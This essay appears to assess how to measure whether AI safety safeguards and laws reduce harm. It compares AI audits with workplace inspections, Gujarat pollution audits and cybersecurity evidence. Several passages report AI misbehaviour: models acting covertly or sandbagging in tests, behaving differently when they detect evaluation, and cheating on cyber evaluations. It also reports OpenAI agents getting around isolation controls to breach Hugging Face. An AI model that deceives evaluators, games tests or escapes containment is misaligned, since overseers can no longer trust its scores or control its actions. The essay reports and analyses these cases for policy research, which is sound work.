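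If every safeguard eventually fails, the time an expert needs to break it is a more useful measure than the success rate of attacks. A casual user may well give up after ten minutes. A regulator could require a safeguard to withstand expert attack for a stated number of hours. But the first person to find a jailbreak can share it, so later attackers may not need that time. The measure also becomes outdated if attackers automate the work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

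The 40-fold figure also applies only to biological misuse. Davies says the strength of safeguards varies a lot between kinds of harm, companies and ways of accessing a model. If a law required "robust safeguards" in general, a company might comply while protecting its model well in one area and badly in the rest.

### Training a model not to act covertly

Filters and data removal mainly defend against people who misuse a model. Another worry is that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes and hide it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a safeguard against this, described in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training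 tasks, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

The formula above gives an efficacy of 97%, about the same as for Anthropic's classifiers, but this figure is harder to trust. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

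### Measuring the harm itself

All of these tests measure only what a model writes or does. A randomised trial can measure what people achieve with the model's help. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and then compare how many in each group succeed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without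 safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured the danger that a safeguard would have to remove, but it did not test a safeguard.

The main result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

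Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

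The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and forecasters in a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A similar trial of a safeguard would need to be larger. Suppose everyone got AI and a filter covered half of the accounts. At best, the filter would remove the whole advantage of AI, and the success rate among those users would fall to the internet group's 6.6%. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

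| Assumption | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles success, and the filter removes the whole advantage | 13.2% | 6.6% | 640 |
| AI raises success by 40%, and the filter removes the whole advantage | 9.2% | 6.6% | 3,300 |
| AI raises success by 40%, and the filter removes half the advantage | 9.2% | 7.9% | 14,000 |
| Growing cells only, and the filter removes the whole advantage | 68.8% | 55.3% | 400 |

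Hong and colleagues offered each participant 156 hours of laboratory time. At that rate, a trial with 3,300 people would take about half a million hours. An easier task, such as growing cells, would make the trial practical, but it is a much weaker proxy for making a weapon. Counting the steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis, is probably a better compromise because it yields some information from people who never finish.

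The researchers would also have to train a filter to block the harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for weapons work, because a filter built to stop questions about weapons might ignore them. They would need participants who were motivated to get around the filter. They could also let blocked participants switch to another company's model, which would show how much of the harm the filter seems to prevent would still happen through other models.

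### From the test to the world

Bengio and colleagues reviewed 17 kinds of technical safeguard in their 2026 report and listed a weakness for each. For example, they rated content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. They concluded that evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI is still limited. Safeguards can perform differently in tests than in real use for several reasons, some of which lead tests to overstate their effectiveness and others to understate it.

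A fixed set of test prompts doesn't show how attackers will adapt to a safeguard. Sharma and colleagues improved their classifiers after the red-teaming and found that the old prompts succeeded less often, but warned that this result might not be representative because nobody had attacked the new version specifically. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train models against known attacks and attackers find new ones. Measurements of efficacy can therefore go out of date, so a requirement that relies on them needs repeated tests. However, paid experts may be far more skilled than most of the people a filter has to stop, in which case the test understates how much protection the filter gives.

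Tests of safeguards can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have behaved differently in training and deployment, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Comparing a model with and without a safeguard doesn't automatically correct for this. If the model without the safeguard hides its bad behaviour during the test, the safeguard has less to remove and looks less effective than it is. If the safeguard's training makes the model better at noticing tests, the safeguard looks more effective than it is. Models can also exploit flaws in a test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Under their frameworks, companies use such capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a misleading score could leave a dangerous model with weak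 safeguards.

Short tests can miss harms that take time. A filter test ends when the model has answered, but a person may take months to become dependent on a chatbot or to lose the habit of checking its advice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI came to think it was less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Developers also can't recall open-weight models, so an attacker has years to do better than a test that lasted 17 hours.

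A model's test scores may not reflect what people learn from long experience with it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models trained to sound warm, which became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

The published results are also incomplete, because developers run many of the tests on their own products and choose which results to release. Bengio and colleagues found that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards. For example, several leading developers have said that they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. If a company tested 20 safeguards that didn't work at the usual 5% significance threshold, it could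 expect one to look effective by chance, and readers who saw only that result couldn't tell that chance had produced it.

Hong and colleagues guarded against this by registering their main outcome before the trial began, and they published a result that was neither alarming nor very reassuring. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, which advised on the design but had no authority over it. A regulator could ask developers to register tests in the same way, so that it could at least see when a result was missing.

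### What a failed test can rule out

These doubts mostly concern safeguards that pass their tests. A failure can be informative even when the test is artificial, because a safeguard that doesn't work under favourable conditions is unlikely to work under worse ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They found no compelling evidence that this helped, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. That result gives legislators a good reason not to require the technique.

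Methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge also look like a poor basis for a rule on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that attackers could undo the forgetting with fewer than 100 training examples. A rule that relied on such a method alone would add paperwork and might create false confidence.

A failed trial rules out a safeguard only if the trial could have detected a success, and small trials often can't. A filter trial with an interval as wide as the one Hong and colleagues found would not show that the filter was useless. The stand-in can also be at fault. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made their models better at guessing multiple-choice answers without teaching them dangerous biology. They also blame the way they wrote the documents, so a more careful version might still work.

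How much a safeguard's failure counts against a requirement also depends on how strict the requirement is. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which is strong evidence against requiring a filter nobody can defeat, since no developer it has tested could comply. The same finding is compatible with requiring a filter that takes an expert at least seven hours to defeat, because at least one company has already built one.

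## Comparing developers and places under different rules

Laboratory tests measure how well a safeguard works, but they can't show how many developers adopt it because of a rule, or how much of the harm moves elsewhere. Once a rule is in force, researchers can try to measure its whole effect by comparing the developers or places it covers with those it doesn't. They use the uncovered group to estimate what would have happened without the rule, so the two groups need to be alike in everything else that affects harm.

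### Finding a comparison group

Random assignment, which the trial with laboratory novices used, gives the most trustworthy comparison. A regulator draws lots to decide which companies must follow a rule first, or which ones to inspect. Researchers still have to assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other. If an inspected company warns its neighbours and they fix their own problems too, the comparison will understate the effect of inspection. The comparison also depends on companies mostly staying in their assigned groups.

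Legislatures often introduce a rule in some places before others, though they rarely choose the order at random. Researchers use this staggered introduction to compare places where the rule has begun with places still waiting for it, and repeat the comparison as each new place joins. They must assume that the order is unrelated to where harm was about to rise or fall anyway, and that nobody complies early. If a rule's effect grows over the years, places that have long had it are a poor comparison for places that have just adopted it, because harm in the earlier places may still be falling.

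When a rule starts everywhere it will apply on the same day, researchers can still make a before-and-after comparison with an unaffected group:

effect = change in the covered group − change in the uncovered group

Suppose two states each have 40 incidents a year. One passes a rule and its count falls to 28, while the other has no such rule and its count falls to 36. Subtracting the second state's drop of 4 from the first state's drop of 12 gives an estimate that the rule prevented 8 incidents a year. Comparing only the first state's counts before and after the rule would overstate the effect, because 4 of the 12 incidents would probably have disappeared anyway. The method doesn't require the states to start at the same level, but it assumes that their counts would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the states followed similar trends beforehand.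 Similar trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it, because something else may happen in one state in the same year as the rule.

New York's AI law imposes its duties a year after California's, but the two laws mostly bind the same few developers, who sell the same models across the country. A developer that improves its safeguards to comply with California's law will probably improve them for New Yorkers too, so New York in 2026 was not unaffected by it. Frontier developers below California's revenue threshold of $500 million are a slightly better comparison, because they don't have to write a safety framework. But it would be hard to argue that the risks from small and large developers would have followed the same trend without the law.

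### Inspecting workplaces by lottery

Workplace safety is much easier to study because there are many workplaces and injuries are common. California's safety regulator randomly selected some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been selected. At the inspected firms, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the comparison firms. The 95% confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. If so, they correspond to falls of about 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in cost. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or firms' survival.

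The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that this was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its names, so they could not tell which firms had been in the lottery but not been drawn. They picked comparison firms in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no recent inspection. Some of these may have been drawn in the lottery but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The researchers therefore used the before-and-after method on data from 1996 to 2006, and showed that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The Department rated the causal evidence as "moderate".

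The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery for workplace inspections that had complete records. The lottery covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. Over about four years, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than workplaces that were not chosen. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). If inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time.

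Inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces chosen by the lottery, and within three years they had also visited 24% of the others. Dividing the 3% reduction by 0.8 to account for the missed visits gives a reduction of about 4% for each workplace inspected. That is still too low if visits to the comparison group prevented injuries there. In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%, and that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many by sending inspectors where a visit would prevent the most injuries.

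The 3% figure is the effect of putting a workplace on the inspectors' list, which in practice doesn't always lead to a visit, and the 9% figure is the effect of a visit. A legislature deciding whether to fund inspectors of AI companies would want something like the 3% figure. Neither figure measures the effect of the safety rules themselves, because every workplace in both groups had to follow them.

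### Changing who pays the auditor

AI laws rely more on auditors hired by the developer than on government inspectors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two other economists tested how well this arrangement works in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The system's rules were strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. A factory that filed no audit could have its water and electricity cut off. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

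As Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the trial covered 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
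3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, where auditors did not know that their readings might be checked. There, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from hiring better auditors.

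A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system than among those in the old one, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest audit. This is rare evidence for each step from better information to less harm, but the result depended on a regulator that punished the violations auditors found.

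Because the researchers introduced the four parts together, the trial can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The trial also compared honest audits with largely corrupt ones, so it doesn't show how much pollution an ordinary audit requirement prevents. The requirement had probably done little before the trial, since the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

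### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators describe a milder version of the pressure on Gujarat's auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. These accounts make bias plausible, but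 they don't show how often evaluators' reports are wrong.

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Under AB 1405, only auditors registered with the state may sell audits of compliance with state AI law from January 2029 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). They may not review their own earlier work or take a job if an outside interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 lets evaluators apply for a higher, voluntary status as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to be audited.

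Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both schemes and convened four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives a deadline of May 1, 2027 for publishing the criteria for verification organisations and December 1, 2027 for key work on the auditor registry.

The experts' recommendations, published on November 18, go much further than the laws. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters. The experts also want California to consider having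 officials assign evaluators instead of companies hiring them. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not propose new bills until December 7.

The table sets the four parts of the Gujarat reform beside the closest measures for AI audits.

| Gujarat reform | Closest measure for AI audits |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators |
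| Flat fee from a central fund | Illinois bars fees that depend on the result; Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators |
| Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | Siegel-Singh proposes that evaluators share their work so that others can judge it |
| Higher pay for accuracy | California's experts would let the state revoke an auditor's licence |

California's new laws look more like the system that failed in Gujarat than the one that replaced it. The failed system had certified auditors, limits on how long they could work for one factory, and penalties for false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The experts' proposal on assignment would change who chooses the auditor. They also propose a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund public computing, so they seem to expect companies to keep paying. Siegel-Singh's pooled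 fund, which Anthropic has endorsed, would change how auditors are paid.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries that companies will do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment. The Gujarat trial suggests that mandatory audits can still be useful. Audits were mandatory for both groups of factories, and the reform still made auditors more honest and factories cleaner. But the factories had to meet a legal limit, whereas an AI developer whose audit only compares its conduct with its own framework might respond to an honest auditor by making that framework less demanding.

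Measuring an AI evaluator's honesty would also be harder. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams that attack the same safeguard may get different results because one is more skilled or makes more attempts. A dishonest or timid evaluator might leave out the test most likely to go badly, without reporting anything false. For a repeated evaluation to be informative, a regulator would have to fix the tests and the amount of effort in advance.

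With such a protocol, California could run its own trial even with only a few large developers. It could randomly select half of the evaluations in which the developer would choose the evaluator, assign an evaluator in the rest, and have a second team repeat the work. About 40 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false reports as large as Gujarat's, from 29% to 6%. The state would need more evaluations if results from the same developer tended to be similar, but the trial would still be feasible within a few years. It would measure the quality of the information but not the effect on harm.

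### New York City's audits of hiring software

One AI audit requirement, New York City's Local Law 144, has been in force long enough for researchers to study. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%).

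The law covers a tool only if the employer considers nothing but the tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them has to publish an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law, so these figures don't mean that 95% of employers did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers who comply but not the ones who don't.

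The published audits are also weak evidence about discrimination. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Nearly all the published audits reported rates above that threshold, but employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private. Local Law 144 allows a fine of up to $1,500 a day, whereas publishing a rate below the threshold could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

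The city's own enforcement did not fill the gap. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit that found the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A summary of the audit reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) explains that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. The official record was therefore least reliable for those employers.

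Researchers who check whether AI companies have kept voluntary commitments, such as the ones the White House brokered in 2023, can score each company on what it has made public. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose this will score no better than one that does nothing. Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't would not show whether the commitments made a difference, since careful companies may be more likely to sign.

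All of these figures measure compliance, not harm. The Gujarat researchers could say more because they measured the pollution themselves.

### Why catastrophes are too rare to compare

The inspection studies could detect small effects because injuries are frequent. If 2.4 fewer injuries was a 9% drop, a typical workplace in the federal lottery would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. The catastrophes defined in the state AI laws are too rare for the same method to work.

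Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a rule reduces it to 0.5%. The standard formula for the number of observations needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the yearly chance without the rule and *p*₂ the chance with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One observation is one developer for one year. The result is about 4,700 developer-years in each group. With ten developers split evenly, the comparison would take about 940 years, and roughly 70 catastrophes would be expected in that time.

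| Yearly chance without the rule | Yearly chance with the rule | Developer-years in each group | Years with ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 940 |
| 1% | 0 | 780 | 156 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 86 |

Even if a rule prevented every catastrophe, it would take 150 years to show that it worked. This estimate is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays the same and that accidents at different developers are independent. But models change within months, and a single catastrophe would probably lead every developer and government to change their approach, which would end the comparison.

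A shorter period without a catastrophe is weak evidence either way. After ten years, five developers without the rule would have a 61% chance of having caused no catastrophe, and five with it would have a 78% chance.

### Counting smaller failures instead

Researchers can instead count events that are more frequent than catastrophes and tend to come before them, such as a model getting out of its test environment. If each developer had 50 of these events a year and a rule halved them, one year of data from one developer in each group would be enough to detect the difference, provided the events were independent. Developers differ, so a study would need several in each group, but it could still finish in a few years.

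A count of precursors can mislead because some are more dangerous than others. Suppose there are 100 a year, of which 90 are careless mistakes that could never become a catastrophe and 10 each have a 0.1% chance of becoming one. The yearly risk is then about 1%. A rule that prevents 80 of the careless mistakes would cut the count by 80% without changing the risk. A rule can also reduce the risk without changing the count. For example, the emergency shutdown that California's experts recommend might keep a model's escape from becoming a disaster, but the escape would still happen and be counted.

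A change in how people record precursors can look like a change in how often they happen. In Gujarat, the reform led auditors to report higher pollution than they would have before, while actual pollution fell. A researcher who relied on the auditors' reports could have concluded that the reform had failed. In New York City, the agency that enforces Local Law 144 now has a larger budget and staff and is stepping up enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), so it may record more violations even if more employers are complying. California's experts want developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If the legislature agrees, the number of reported incidents will probably rise whether or not AI becomes more dangerous.

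Companies may also learn to lower the count without lowering the risk, especially if a high count brings penalties. Gujarat's factories knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have switched on their pollution controls just for that day. A developer could similarly train a model to pass the test a regulator uses to count failures.

Duflo and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having outside engineers take the same measurements at factories in both groups. A study of AI developers could likewise have one team run the same tests on every developer's models, whether or not the rule applies to that developer. The team would keep the tests secret, and regulators would not use the results for enforcement. This would give researchers a fair count of precursors, but they would still need separate evidence that fewer precursors mean fewer catastrophes.

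## Learning from incidents

A single incident can show where a requirement fell short, but not how much the requirement reduces harm, because that takes a comparison. A large collection of incidents can support a comparison if someone has also recorded the times when nothing went wrong.

An investigator first needs to know which requirements were in force and whether the developer followed them, because that determines what the incident is evidence about.

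| What the investigator finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No requirement covered the activity | The rules leave out part of the risk |
| A requirement applied, but the developer ignored it | Enforcement is weak; the safeguard itself is still untested |
| The developer followed the requirement, but the safeguard failed | The safeguard's efficacy in the field is below 100% |
| The safeguard held, but the harm happened another way | The rule displaces some harm instead of preventing it |

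The investigator also needs to know how often the same conditions led to no incident. Suppose 20 companies out of 1,000 suffer a break-in, and 15 of the 20 used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. The 20 incident reports don't show whether users of the measure had break-ins more or less often than other companies, because that depends on how many of the 1,000 used it. If 900 did, 1.7% of the users had a break-in, compared with 5% of the others. If only 600 did, the figures are 2.5% for the users and 1.25% for the others.

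Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but didn't, can be as informative as accidents. A near miss is evidence for a safeguard if the safeguard prevented the harm, but if luck prevented it, the lack of harm doesn't show that the system is safe. *Counting the costs*, a report on measuring cybersecurity by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, cites security researcher Dan Geer's analysis of malware from 2001. With fairly trivial changes, the malware could have blocked emergency calls across the United States, and Geer attributed the escape to luck.

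### Ranking security controls

Cybersecurity researchers have an advantage over AI researchers because companies buy insurance against break-ins. An insurer knows which customers made a claim and which didn't, so it has the records of safe operation that incident reports lack.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, used such data to rank security controls, the measures organisations take against attackers. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that linked controls to outcomes at real organisations facing real attackers. Several of the industry studies used insurance claims. The academic studies mostly used earlier signs of trouble, such as infected devices, which don't always lead to a loss.

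They left out paper exercises for good reason. One earlier study tested the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme on four imaginary companies, using a random sample of known vulnerabilities. The scheme at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the vulnerabilities that affected the companies. But real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random, and real companies often install patches late.

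The 18 studies yielded 128 results, which measured too many different things to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Attack surface management came first. It reduces the number of systems and services that an attacker can reach from outside, for instance by closing unused network connections. Installing security fixes quickly came second.

The table gives some results from one of the studies, in which the insurance broker Marsh compared organisations' questionnaire answers with their claims. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage using the efficacy formula applied earlier to AI safeguards.

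| Control | Chance of a claim without it, divided by chance with it | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down weak points) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring individual devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

These percentages don't show what each control would achieve if a law required it, because the organisations chose their own controls and may have differed in other ways. Multi-factor authentication, for example, came last of the 11 controls that Marsh tested, yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may have introduced it patchily, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. The result could also be spurious, since Marsh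 tested each control separately.

Another of the studies shows how a control can seem more effective than it is. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step has no obvious effect on whether an organisation can restore its files, so the difference probably arises because organisations that adopt it are better at security in general.

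Woods and Seymour admit several other biases. Researchers mostly studied controls they could observe by scanning a network from outside, so a low or missing rank may only mean that a control is hard to measure. "Hardening" meant different things in different studies. The industry studies had no academic peer review and often omitted details of their methods, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a finding that its own product doesn't work. Vendor bias probably doesn't explain the ranking, however, because an IT team can do both top-ranked tasks without buying much.

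*Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, reaches a different list from Woods and Seymour's by scoring each control on how many of three well-documented studies had singled it out. Three of its top 12 controls are forms of multi-factor authentication, and none is software patching. Woods and Seymour's ranking is closer to actual losses, so it is probably the better guide to what prevents them, but the disagreement shows that cybersecurity researchers haven't settled the order even with insurance data.

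Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that no evidence supports making specific controls compulsory. They also say that such mandates are unlikely to reduce risk, which goes beyond their data because the studies compared organisations with and without a control, not organisations with and without a mandate.

Their argument about patching is stronger. Attackers never exploit about 95% of discovered vulnerabilities, so if a law required companies to fix every one within a set number of days, most of the work would be wasted. The US government instead publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, so companies can see what to fix first.

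### How compulsory password changes went out of favour

For over a quarter of a century, security experts advised organisations to make users change their passwords regularly, though hardly anyone had tested this advice. It seemed sensible because a thief could use a stolen password only until the next change, and someone trying to guess a password would have to start again after each change.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter published what they believed was the first measurement. They obtained the password histories of defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. They cracked as many passwords as they could, which gave them 7,752 accounts with at least one known password that the user had later replaced. They then wrote a program that started from the old password and tried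 the small changes people tend to make, such as raising a number by one.

The program found the new password for 41% of the accounts, taking under three seconds each on average. This assumes that the attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and can test unlimited guesses. When a login page allowed only a few guesses, the program still succeeded for 17% of the accounts. The researchers had chosen accounts with a password they could crack, so these users may have been more careless than average. Even if the program had failed on every other account in the original set of just over 10,000, it would have broken into about 30% of the full set.

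FTC's *Time to rethink mandatory password changes* (2016), a post by the US consumer protection regulator, describes a second study, from Carleton University. The study showed mathematically that frequent changes only slightly hinder an attacker who tries every possible password. An attacker with time to try every password once is certain to find one that never changes. If the password changed at random after every guess, the attacker would still have about a 63% chance of finding it with the same number of guesses.

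The evidence that compulsory password changes made security worse was weaker than the evidence that they did little good. Many experts believed that users who expected to change their passwords chose weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no comparable data from a system without compulsory changes, and the FTC acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had done a controlled study. Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues later examined the question with two surveys in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, but the surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did.

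The official advice changed slowly. In 2009 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, said that password changes helped with some compromises but not others, and left organisations to weigh the drawbacks. In 2017 its guidelines said that services "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes, and NIST explained that users tend to change their old password in predictable ways. Fifteen years after the North Carolina study, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) strengthened this to "SHALL NOT", while still requiring a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. That revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST.

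The researchers cast doubt on the rule requiring regular password changes without counting break-ins. They tested its assumption that a new password would keep out someone who knew the old one. Reports of individual break-ins could easily have seemed to support the rule. If a thief had used a year-old password, an investigator might well have recommended more frequent changes.

### The AI incidents of 2026

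Nobody has claims data on AI developers comparable to the insurers' data on break-ins, but the incidents of 2026 give some information about particular requirements.

The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents most directly tested the requirement to isolate a model during dangerous tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, so those controls were evidently too weak. The breach provides less evidence about the safeguards on public products, because the model mainly responsible was internal and the safeguards were reduced for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a safeguard that could have helped but did not apply it to its own research. Outsiders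 could check the claim by running the incident records through those guardrails.

The law may have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, so experts doubt that it covers the breach, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a report by the German technology site Hardwareluxx. A Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. California's law is clearer on this point because it requires large developers' frameworks to address the risks of using models internally.

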